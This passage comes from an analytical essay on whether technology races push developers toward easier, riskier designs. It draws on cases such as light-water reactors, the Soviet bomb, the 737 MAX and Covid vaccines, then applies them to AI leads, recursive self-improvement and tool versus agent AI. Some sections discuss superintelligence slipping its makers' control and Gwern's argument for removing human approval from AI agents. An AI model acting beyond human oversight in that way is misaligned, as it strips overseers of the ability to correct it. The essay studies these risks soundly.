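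The study is mostly about how carefully teams work, because they hurried through one kind of project instead of switching to another. It also offers some evidence about which projects teams choose. The proteins that drew the most competition were the most important ones, and they were not noticeably smaller or simpler than the rest. This looks more like the crowding into valuable problems that Hopenhayn and Squintani described than a rush towards the easiest ones.

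### The light-water reactor

Statistical studies can separate the effect of rivals from other causes when they cover hundreds of similar projects. States and large manufacturers rarely make comparable choices often enough for that, so the evidence about them comes mainly from individual histories, which have no comparison group. Writers also tend to choose cases because they know how they ended, and a company that ignored its rivals and quietly built the better design is less likely to become a famous case. A history can still show whether a harder option existed and what the decision-makers knew at the time.

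The light-water reactor is a common example of an inferior technology that won. It uses ordinary water to slow neutrons, which sustains the chain reaction, and to carry away heat. In the 1950s, engineers had several alternatives. Britain and France built reactors that used graphite to slow neutrons and gas to remove heat, while Canada used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

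Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributed the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early for submarines and did much to develop them. Submarines need compact reactors, and the water-cooled design suited them well. The Navy also tried a harder option, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*. The system leaked, and the Navy replaced it with a water-cooled reactor at the end of the 1950s.

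The first full-scale civilian nuclear power station in the United States opened in 1957 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with a light-water reactor adapted from one that the Navy had planned for an aircraft carrier. By then, light water was the easiest option for American companies because the armed forces had already paid for much of the work of learning how to build such reactors. Light-water reactors also need enriched uranium, which the United States could produce in plants left over from the wartime bomb programme. Britain and France had little or no enriched uranium to spare, so a reactor that ran on natural uranium was easier for them. Each country began with a design that suited what it already had, which supports the trivial reading.

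Rivalry influenced the American choice of reactor. Cold War spending paid for the Navy's submarines, and American officials wanted a working power station quickly because the Soviet Union and Britain were building their own. A less hurried government might have spent longer comparing designs, but it isn't clear that it would have chosen a different one, since a reactor that already worked at sea would still have been attractive.

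Cowan explained light water's continued lead by increasing returns, in which a technology improves as more people use it. This explanation doesn't require a race. Suppose the first light-water plant costs 100, the first gas-cooled plant costs 90, and each plant built makes the next one of its type 2 cheaper. If the Navy has already built ten light-water reactors, the next one costs 80. A power company will buy that instead of a gas-cooled plant at 90, which lowers the price of the next light-water plant to 78. The gas-cooled plant would be cheaper if engineers had equal experience with both, but no single buyer has a reason to pay for that experience.

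The early choice of light water may also have affected safety. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that the industry's accumulated knowledge of light water discouraged engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. It is less clear whether the alternatives available in the 1950s were safer, and light water was not the most dangerous of the designs available. Graphite reactors were involved in both the Windscale fire of 1957 and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, though neither was the gas-cooled type that Britain built for its power stations in the 1950s.

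### The first Soviet bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of that bomb in 1945. Soviet scientists were also working on their own design, which they tested in 1951. It was lighter than the copy and produced an explosion of about 38 kilotons instead of 22.

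The American design was the easier option because it had already worked. Rivalry also influenced the decision. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, acknowledged in the early 1990s that his team had copied the bomb. He said that relations with the United States were so tense, and the first test so important, that any other choice would have been irresponsible. This is a rare case in which someone who helped make the decision cited the race as a reason for choosing the easier design over a better one.

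The race may not have been decisive. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project, had headed Stalin's secret police, and the scientists had good reason to fear what would happen if the test failed. That would have made a proven design attractive even without a foreign rival. A government in no hurry would probably also have copied a working blueprint first, if only to learn from it.

However, the blueprint that made this option easy existed only because the Americans had succeeded first. In any race where the laggard can copy the leader, the laggard's easiest project is often whatever the leader has just built, even if it would have been hard to invent.

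The Soviet atomic bomb project is also a poor example of a winner-take-all race, since the Soviet Union had already lost the race to be first. It hurried because coming second was still valuable, as a bomb of its own would end the American monopoly. Building a copy of the American bomb first didn't prevent it from building a better one two years later. The better bomb was more destructive, so nothing in the episode suggests that the race displaced a safer technology.

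### Boeing and the 737

Boeing's 737 comes closer than the other cases to showing one developer's choice before and after a rival acted. The 737 first flew in 1967, and Boeing had been considering a completely new aircraft of about the same size. In December 2010 its main competitor, Airbus, announced that it would offer the A320 with new engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Two months later Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, still said the company was leaning towards a new aircraft, but later in 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead.

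By July, Airbus had taken hundreds of orders, and American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was preparing to buy from Airbus. American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing, including 100 re-engined 737s, a model Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing's board approved the aircraft, later named the 737 MAX, at the end of August.

New engines were the easier option because they would cost much less than a new aircraft, be ready years earlier, and let airlines keep using pilots who already flew the 737. The timing suggests that Airbus caused the switch, but Boeing's managers also had fresh reasons to avoid another big project. The company's most recent new aircraft, the 787, was more than three years late and far over budget. Without a rival, Boeing might have built the new aircraft, or it might have kept selling the 737 with its old engines.

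The two companies divide the market for aircraft of this size between them, so second place is worth a great deal. But an airline that chooses one manufacturer trains its pilots and mechanics on those aircraft and may keep them for decades. A contest for a large order can be close to winner-take-all even though the market as a whole isn't. Boeing appears to have reacted to the threat of losing one such order.

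Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software to compensate, but in both crashes a faulty reading from a single sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly. A US House committee that investigated the crashes concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to Boeing's failures.

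Boeing made two separate decisions during the race. It kept the old airframe, and it then let the software rely on one sensor and told pilots very little about the software. It could have re-engined the 737 and still used two sensors, as it does in the version that returned to service. A completely new aircraft would have had its own faults. The 787 was a new design, and regulators grounded it in 2013 after its batteries overheated and one caught fire. The crashes are therefore stronger evidence that competition reduced Boeing's caution than that the easier design was bound to be less safe.

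### The Manhattan Project

The United States began its atomic bomb programme largely because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Despite that fear, the Americans paid for several ways of making bomb material at once rather than putting everything into the most promising one. This suggests that racing does not always lead people to concentrate on the easiest option.

An atomic bomb needed either uranium enriched in its rarer form, uranium-235, or plutonium, which had to be made in a reactor. In May 1942 the programme's scientific leaders considered three ways of enriching uranium and two kinds of reactor. No method was clearly better than the others, and the leaders thought Germany might be ahead in building a bomb, so they recommended developing all five. The government dropped one enrichment method, the centrifuge, later that year but added another in 1944.

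This was a sensible way to race when nobody knew which method would work. If five methods each have an independent 40% chance of succeeding in time, trying all five instead of one raises a programme's chance of success from 40% to about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵). A government with plenty of money and little time will pay for the extra methods, including some that look difficult. A project with no deadline could try them one after another and stop when one worked, so in this case competition probably led the Americans to build more of the harder options than they otherwise would have.

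The Manhattan Project's leaders would probably have guessed wrong if they had picked a single method. No enrichment plant could do the whole job quickly enough, so in 1945 engineers passed uranium through three kinds of plant in turn. For the plutonium bomb, scientists had planned to use a simple gun that fired one piece of the metal into another, but in 1944 they learned that plutonium from their reactors would start reacting too early. They turned to implosion, a much harder method that a small group had been studying since 1943, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from every side.

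The gun design still worked for uranium, and the two kinds of bomb were ready within weeks of each other. A plutonium bomb, which had the harder design, exploded first, in a test in July 1945. The United States dropped the untested uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and another plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

The German programme was far behind. By early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and German scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 American investigators found papers showing how little progress the Germans had made. As Harris's argument implies, believing the race was close was enough to make the Americans hurry. But they kept working after they learned the truth, and even after Germany surrendered, by which time the American government intended to use the bomb against Japan. The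 physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project once he knew that Germany had no bomb, and almost nobody followed him.

The Manhattan Project shows that a racer can pursue both an easy option and a hard one, but it cost about $2 billion at the time, which few organisations could have afforded. It also provides little evidence about safer technologies, because all its methods were meant to produce the same kind of weapon.

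### Covid-19 vaccines and a common rule

The companies that chose vaccines in 2020 also raced each other, and they too tried several technologies. The US government supported vaccines based on messenger RNA (mRNA), harmless viruses and proteins because it didn't know which would succeed. No regulator had ever approved an mRNA vaccine for general use, so a cautious observer might well have ranked it among the harder options, but it turned out to be the fastest. Bryan and colleagues note that Pfizer and BioNTech, which used mRNA, were the first to report results from a final-stage trial in preparation for a regulatory filing, on 9 November 2020. That was 343 days after the date the researchers use as the start of the pandemic.

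These companies ran large trials despite the race. Pfizer and BioNTech's included more than 43,000 people, and Moderna's about 30,000. In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would expect a COVID-19 vaccine to prevent at least half of cases. In October it added that companies should follow at least half of their participants for two months after the last dose before asking for emergency approval. Pfizer had hoped to have results by the end of October, but its chief executive then said it could not apply until the third week of November, when it would have enough safety data.

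Under the rule, a company that applied with an unfinished trial would have been refused, so dropping precautions would not have brought its vaccine to market any sooner. Companies saved time instead by overlapping stages of testing that they would normally have run one after another. They also started manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, often with government money. This put money at risk rather than patients, because the companies would have thrown the doses away if a vaccine had failed.

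Vaccine makers had commercial as well as regulatory reasons for caution. In September 2020, nine of them publicly promised not to seek approval without evidence from a large trial. They were selling to healthy people, many of whom were already nervous, and a harmful vaccine could have damaged every company's sales. Some of the companies might have run full trials even if the FDA had asked for less.

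Russia's conduct suggests that the rules did matter. Its health ministry approved the Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after tests on 76 people and before the large trial had begun. President Putin announced it as the world's first registered Covid-19 vaccine, and it was named after the Soviet satellite that had beaten the Americans into space. The developers later reported that it was about 92% effective, so the gamble may have worked, but nobody could have known that in August. The comparison is imperfect because Russia's government was a competitor, while the FDA had no vaccine to promote.

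A common rule is more likely to hold back a racing company when the people who check its work don't also work for it. The Federal Aviation Administration had to certify the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, but the agency let Boeing employees do much of that work, and its officials did not fully understand the new software. The vaccine makers, by contrast, had to show their trial data to FDA scientists and an outside panel of experts before they could sell any doses in the United States.

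## How much the winner would gain

In the earlier example with two designs, a developer with a rival gave up the safer design only if second place was worth less than about 64% as much as first place. Harris thought second place in AI would be worth almost nothing. If he was wrong, developers have much less reason to build the easiest kind of AI first, but they may still do so if they share his belief.

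### Harris's 500,000 years

Harris derived his figure from how fast a machine could think. In the transcript of his talk on DigitalCast, he imagines a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he says, so the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it. In one week it would do a million weeks of intellectual work, or about 19,000 years, which he rounds to 20,000. At that rate, he thinks, a six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years of work.

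The arithmetic is right, but the million-fold figure applies only to the speed of the components. An AI may need an enormous number of circuit operations to produce one useful idea, so fast circuits don't guarantee fast thinking. Harris also compares the leader with a rival that has no such machine, but a rival six months behind would probably have a slightly worse one that also thinks very quickly.

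Research involves more than thinking, too. Biologists wait for cells to grow, and AI researchers wait for computers to finish training a model. If a share *b* of the work can't go any faster and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1/(*b* + (1 − *b*)/*k*)

With Harris's figure of a million for *k*, this gives:

| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | Overall speed-up | Progress made in six months |
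|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 times | 500,000 years |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 times | 500 years |
| 1% | about 100 times | 50 years |
| 10% | about 10 times | 5 years |
| 50% | about 2 times | 1 year |

So even if Harris is wrong by a factor of 100,000, the winner might still gain a great deal. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, and a five-year lead in every military technology could be a bigger advantage.

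### How a short lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the gap between projects with the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, so his argument doesn't depend on a figure like Harris's. If the transition takes a few days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will finish before the rival begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be making the transition at the same time, and none may get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

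Bostrom also considered whether a leader would use such an advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not try to rule the world with them. He thought that doubts and internal disagreements often hold human organisations back, and that a superintelligent AI might not have them.

The main reason to expect a quick transition is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the goal as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a 2025 interview, he compares it to adding ten million people who could each win a Nobel Prize in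 any field. He expects this to give a country a lot of power, partly through intelligence work and the control of drone swarms. But if three companies reached that point within a few months of each other, there would be no obvious winner, because each would have its own population of AI geniuses.

Compounding alone does not lengthen the leader's lead in time. Suppose a company's pace of research depends only on how good its own AI is. A rival six months behind will match the leader's current AI, and therefore its current pace, in six months. The rival stays six months behind, however fast the leader gets.

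The difference in capability still grows. Suppose the leader makes half a year of ordinary progress in the first six months, and the amount doubles every six months after that. After two years, its six-month lead equals four years of ordinary progress, and after four years it equals 64 years. At some point that could be enough to defeat the rival, if the leader acts before the six months are up. In practice, the rival may shorten the gap by copying, or the leader may lengthen it by using its profits to buy more computers.

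### Technologies nobody won

Scott Alexander's essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, starts with electricity, cars and computers. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich too, but companies such as Toyota later became just as important. The clearest exception Alexander finds is the atomic bomb, which a country either has or doesn't have. A country without stealth bombers still has aircraft that are only a little easier to detect. He thinks AI is mostly like the stealth bomber, because a company two years behind still has a model, only a worse one.

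Alexander accepts that there would be a real race if AI could pass some threshold and then improve itself almost without limit overnight. But he thinks the winner would almost certainly lose control, because nobody would have time to find the faults in one version before the next arrived. He concludes that people can't argue both that AI's dangers can be dismissed because it is an ordinary technology and that winning matters too much to slow down. His reasoning is that a country can catch up if it falls behind in an ordinary technology, and that safety matters more than speed if AI is not ordinary.

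This argument's weakness is that it leaves little room for outcomes between the two cases. Other countries eventually copied Britain's steam engines and factories, but in the meantime the early industrial powers conquered much of the world. Although no single inventor won that race, being late was disastrous for many countries.

A gradual lead can also bring a sudden advantage in one field. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A government that had such a model six months ahead of everyone else could break into many of its enemies' computers before the flaws were fixed, which is a bigger advantage than a slightly better aircraft but far short of ruling the world.

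Alexander adds that if superintelligence went well, he wouldn't much mind who won, because there would be so much wealth that almost any winner could afford to be generous. This probably wouldn't reassure a government deciding whether to trust a hostile rival.

### Stopping a rival that is about to win

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that other states would not let a leader gain a decisive advantage. A state that saw a rival close to dominant AI would have a strong reason to stop the project, because it would expect to be at the rival's mercy if the project succeeded and to share in the disaster if the rival lost control. It could hack the computers to spoil the training, and if that failed, it could attack the data centres or their power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues think such threats are credible because large data centres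 are hard to hide and easy to damage. They expect each power to hold back because it knows the others would sabotage its project, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

If they are right, the leader can expect to gain less from the race than Harris assumed. A leader whose rivals would stop it 60% of the time can expect only 40% of what it would gain by finishing.

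A saboteur has to know when to act, however, and AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. The last improvements might come from new software that looks like ordinary work from outside. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how fast Anthropic's AI was improving. Even with internal data and the company's help, it was still unsure. A foreign intelligence service would have to work without the company's permission and with little time.

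Sabotage may also only delay a project, and bombing a nuclear-armed country could start a war. A leader that expected an attack could spread its computers across many sites, or hurry to finish before anyone noticed, so the threat could make the race faster.

### A prize that could ruin its winner

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman examine the case for the United States to race for superintelligence, which assumes that getting it first would bring a decisive military advantage. They accept this assumption for the sake of argument, but argue that it makes the race extremely dangerous for the United States. Rivals facing permanent defeat might go to war before the race ended. An AI that could overpower a great power's armed forces would also be very hard for its makers to control, and racing would leave them less time to learn how. Even if they did control it,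 the few people in charge could ignore courts and voters, and destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state would prefer that both held back, and races only because it doubts the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

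Some invented numbers illustrate the boundary between the two situations. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 0.6, while a disaster and a rival's victory are both worth 0. A state that races alone is sure to finish first, and its AI turns out safely with probability *s*, so its expected payoff is *s*. The state would prefer mutual restraint if *s* is 0.5, but would prefer to race if *s* is 0.9, even if it trusts its rival completely. If the rival is already racing, joining in is better whenever *s* is above 0, because staying out is worth 0.

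The argument therefore persuades only people who already think superintelligence is very dangerous. Supporters of racing can deny that a powerful weapon must be hard to control, since a nuclear bomb is powerful and has no plans of its own. They can also say that a state with a long lead could give up some of it to work on safety. Amodei has argued for widening the lead of democracies on roughly these grounds, in a passage quoted in Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. This plan works only if the leader does slow down later, when it will be closer to the prize and its rivals will be more frightened.

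### How large leads have been

Leads in AI have so far been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear equal for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Anthropic's more recent lead was shorter. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared companies using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam found that Anthropic's models had been well behind OpenAI's and that Mythos put them narrowly ahead. By the third quarter Anthropic was struggling against OpenAI and others, partly because customers disliked several of its newer models, as Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

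Amodei estimated in November 2026 that American AI companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The Associated Press reported this in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WSOC-TV. Other estimates of the gap with China are near the bottom of his range, such as Rodriguez's six and a half months in *China's AI runs on American chips*. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, so the best free model is probably also about six months behind the best American one.

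Followers stay this close partly because they benefit from the leader's work. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese companies can train their models on the answers of American models (a practice called distillation) and use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and they sometimes steal secrets. The article estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven.

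A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to Rodriguez. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander estimated that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, so a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of 14 to 29 months. Chinese companies seem to have made up at least half of that lead.

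This makes leading less valuable, because the leader pays for discoveries that its followers then get cheaply. A leader that slows down may also lose less of its lead. If following American companies gives China six months of progress, and those companies hold every new model back for six extra months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk's article suggests that the balance between the two countries might then hardly change.

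Comparisons of public models can understate a lead, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Suppose an American company keeps each model to itself for four months and a Chinese company releases its models at once. If the American company's public models are six months ahead, its full lead is ten months.

### What leads have earned

Anthropic's sales show how quickly a company can catch up, and that OpenAI's head start did not secure the market. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated in May that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At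 those rates, a company with a fifth of its rival's revenue would catch up in about a year and a half.

Anthropic's customers could leave it just as quickly. The company warned investors that nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and that many large clients had no long-term contract.

Chinese AI companies have gained much less from being second. Rodriguez reports that the six leading ones together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. This is partly because they lag behind, but also because they have fewer chips and give many of their models away. Still, a few companies share most of the money overall, which is far from both a single winner and equal shares.

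The delay of Mythos gives some idea of what a lead of a few months is worth. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled during the delay, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second. These figures are inferred from the half-year total and from Mowshowitz's figure for the third quarter, $16.8 billion, which was 45% more than in the second. Revenue might have grown faster if Anthropic had released Mythos earlier, but losing part of the lead did not ruin the company.

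Investors did not seem alarmed by a later delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

All these leads were in products that customers use alongside human workers. None let a company disable its rivals or do most of its research without people. An AI that could do those things might be worth far more to its owner, but we can't estimate how much more from past sales. Similarly, no one in 1940 could have estimated the value of an atomic bomb from aircraft makers' experience with slightly better bombers.

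### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If a future lead is going to be worth much more than past ones, AI should first start to speed up AI research. METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct evidence of this so far. Before the study was published in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the study is hard to check.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR put the speed-up at about 2, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

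Anthropic had promised to take stronger precautions once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it reported that it had not reached that point. METR used the company's private numbers to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times. Rodriguez writes that Anthropic has since said in a share-offering document that it has passed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

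METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, and the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of research that Claude does from start to finish, still under human supervision, rose from almost nothing in early 2026 to about a quarter in August.

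Anthropic also reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. He assumes that a line of new code is as useful as a line of old code, and some of his colleagues disagree.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such estimates are unreliable. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report partly for relying on a staff survey, because METR's research had found that people judge these effects badly. Even if the staff are right, overall progress might be only twice as fast. In the formula used for Harris's machine, making 55% of the work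 12 times faster doubles the overall speed.

Part of the acceleration may have ordinary causes. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability. Rodriguez explains that, if so, the test scores imply progress only 1.4 times as fast. The speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with those of other companies, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up.

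Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links an earlier acceleration across the industry to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It found that these models brought a sudden improvement, after which capabilities improved two to three times as fast as before. A new method can therefore speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so the introduction of reasoning models doesn't readily explain a change in October.

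Tests may also exaggerate what AI can do for a research team, because they tend to use tasks with clear right answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than test-based forecasts suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. METR accepts that its finding may hold only for well-specified tasks.

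The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it doesn't show a lead that compounds. A compounding lead would require the leader to pull away from its rivals, and in November Amodei still estimated that American companies were only a few months apart. If they are all speeding up, each month of lead represents more progress than before, but no company is further ahead in time. If the pace doubles, a six-month lead represents what used to be a year of progress. Rodriguez imagines the speed-up continuing until two years of progress take six weeks, at which point a six-month lead would represent about eight years of progress.

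Anthropic seems to think its rivals could copy whatever is making it faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, defended the removal of evidence from METR's report partly because publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A lead is much more likely to become decisive if the methods behind it stay secret.

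### Racing for a prize that may not exist

The possibility that the winner will take everything can affect what developers build even if they aren't sure it will happen. In the example of the two designs, a developer that thinks second place is worth 80% of first would keep the safer design. But if it also sees more than about a 20% chance that second place is worth nothing, the average value of second place falls below 64% of first, and the developer switches. That may be a sensible decision given what it knows, even if second place turns out to be worth 80% after all and it gave up the safer design needlessly.

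Evidence available during a race may not correct the mistake. A leader that gains little from being six months ahead this year can still believe that the next six months will be decisive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this belief has the same effect as real enmity, because the teams act on what they expect to lose.

Qian argues that American fears about China work this way. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, but nobody had a clear answer. For a year, tests had consistently shown Chinese models to be behind, yet people kept describing China as catching up or winning, often by pointing to strengths that have little to do with the most capable models. Her evidence comes partly from conversations, but David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, reasoned similarly. He put the American lead at six to nine months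 and concluded that "every month counts".

Companies can reinforce one another's belief that they can't stop. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If every company thinks this about itself, each will take the others' work on recursive self-improvement as proof that it must continue its own, whether or not any of them would gain a lasting lead.

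The belief may be weaker in China. Alexander argued in late 2025 that Chinese leaders didn't really believe in superintelligence, since they seemed content to stay a year or two behind in models while putting AI into factories and weapons. If he was right, the United States was racing for a decisive prize while China was competing for something else. Chinese leaders could still come to share the belief by watching how hard the Americans were trying to win.

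## Which kinds of AI were built first

The easiest-first claim predicts the order in which developers build kinds of AI, and enough kinds now exist to check it. As with older technologies, the check is circular if people call a technology easier because it came first. If scientists had copied a human brain into software before anyone made a chatbot, a supporter could have said that copying brains must have been easier.

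### Judging difficulty independently

To avoid this, an investigator could compare how much each option would have cost to finish, how long equally well-funded teams would have taken to finish it, or what experts forecast before either was ready.

These measures are imperfect. A neglected option looks expensive partly because few people have looked for a cheaper way to do it. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict, since investors prefer projects that experts expect to succeed. A very large difference in cost is therefore much better evidence than a small one.

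Even a good measure of difficulty can't show whether rivals made developers turn away from the harder option, which the substantive reading requires.

### Brain implants and copied brains

So far, Harris's prediction that standalone AI would arrive before AI joined to human brains has held. Elon Musk is the best-known supporter of the second, harder option. He co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, partly so that people could eventually keep up with AI. In January 2024 Neuralink put its first implant into a person, a paralysed man who learned to move a cursor by thought. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Other groups have used implants to turn attempted speech into text. These implants are medical devices that read a tiny part of the brain's activity, and they don't give an AI human values.

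Musk also funded the easier technology. His company xAI released a chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, two months before his brain-implant company, Neuralink, put its first implant in a person. An owner with no competitors might have held the chatbot back until implants could connect people to it, though the wait would probably not be over yet.

Whole-brain emulation is further off. Scientists have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's entire brain. *Notable progress has been made in whole brain emulation* describes how another group used the map to simulate the brain, with simplified neurons and no body. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. The report describes it as increasingly plausible that scientists could faithfully copy brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as a bee's, perhaps within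 the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

Cost estimates allow a check that doesn't depend on the outcome. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a mouse's brain. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the images would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. For 70 million neurons, that comes to $100–300 each. The cost was about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that it will fall to about $1 by 2030. The next table applies these rates to a whole brain.

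| Cost per neuron | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| $300 (high estimate, 2023) | $21 billion | $26 trillion |
| $100 (low estimate, 2023) | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 (projection for 2030) | $70 million | $86 billion |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. At 2023 rates, mapping the wiring of one human brain would have cost roughly 100,000 times as much. The comparison is crude because it leaves out the decades of research behind GPT-4 and because GPT-4 fell well short of a human mind. But a wiring map is only part of an emulation, and no reasonable correction would eliminate a difference that large.

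Competition explains little of why chatbots came before brain emulation. Fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and none was close to finishing when chatbots arrived. The AI race may have drawn money and talent away from neuroscience, but Yudkowsky predicted the same order in 2006, when few people were racing to build AI.

People also disagree about whether the harder option is safer. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated person would be a mostly aligned AI, with aims that largely match human ones. But it argues that the research would do more harm than good, noting that such a person would be extremely powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity. Bostrom had earlier warned that partial knowledge of the brain might help people build a standalone AI before anyone completed an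 emulation.

### Systems that answer and systems that act

An AI agent acts by itself to reach a goal, such as finding and fixing a fault in a company's software. A tool AI gives an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route but doesn't drive the car. He expected most advanced AI to work like this, and thought it would be much safer than an agent.

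The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen disagreed in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 and later revised. He argued that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, partly because waiting for human approval takes time. As the AI gets better, a company gains more by letting it act alone. If an AI takes a minute to make each decision and a person takes another minute to approve it, removing the person doubles the pace. If the AI becomes ten times faster, each decision takes 6 seconds plus a minute for approval, so removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast.

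Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools. A system that chooses its own experiments can learn more from each one than a system that learns only from the data people give it. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so with enough training, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This second argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the best agent would be as easy to build as the best tool.

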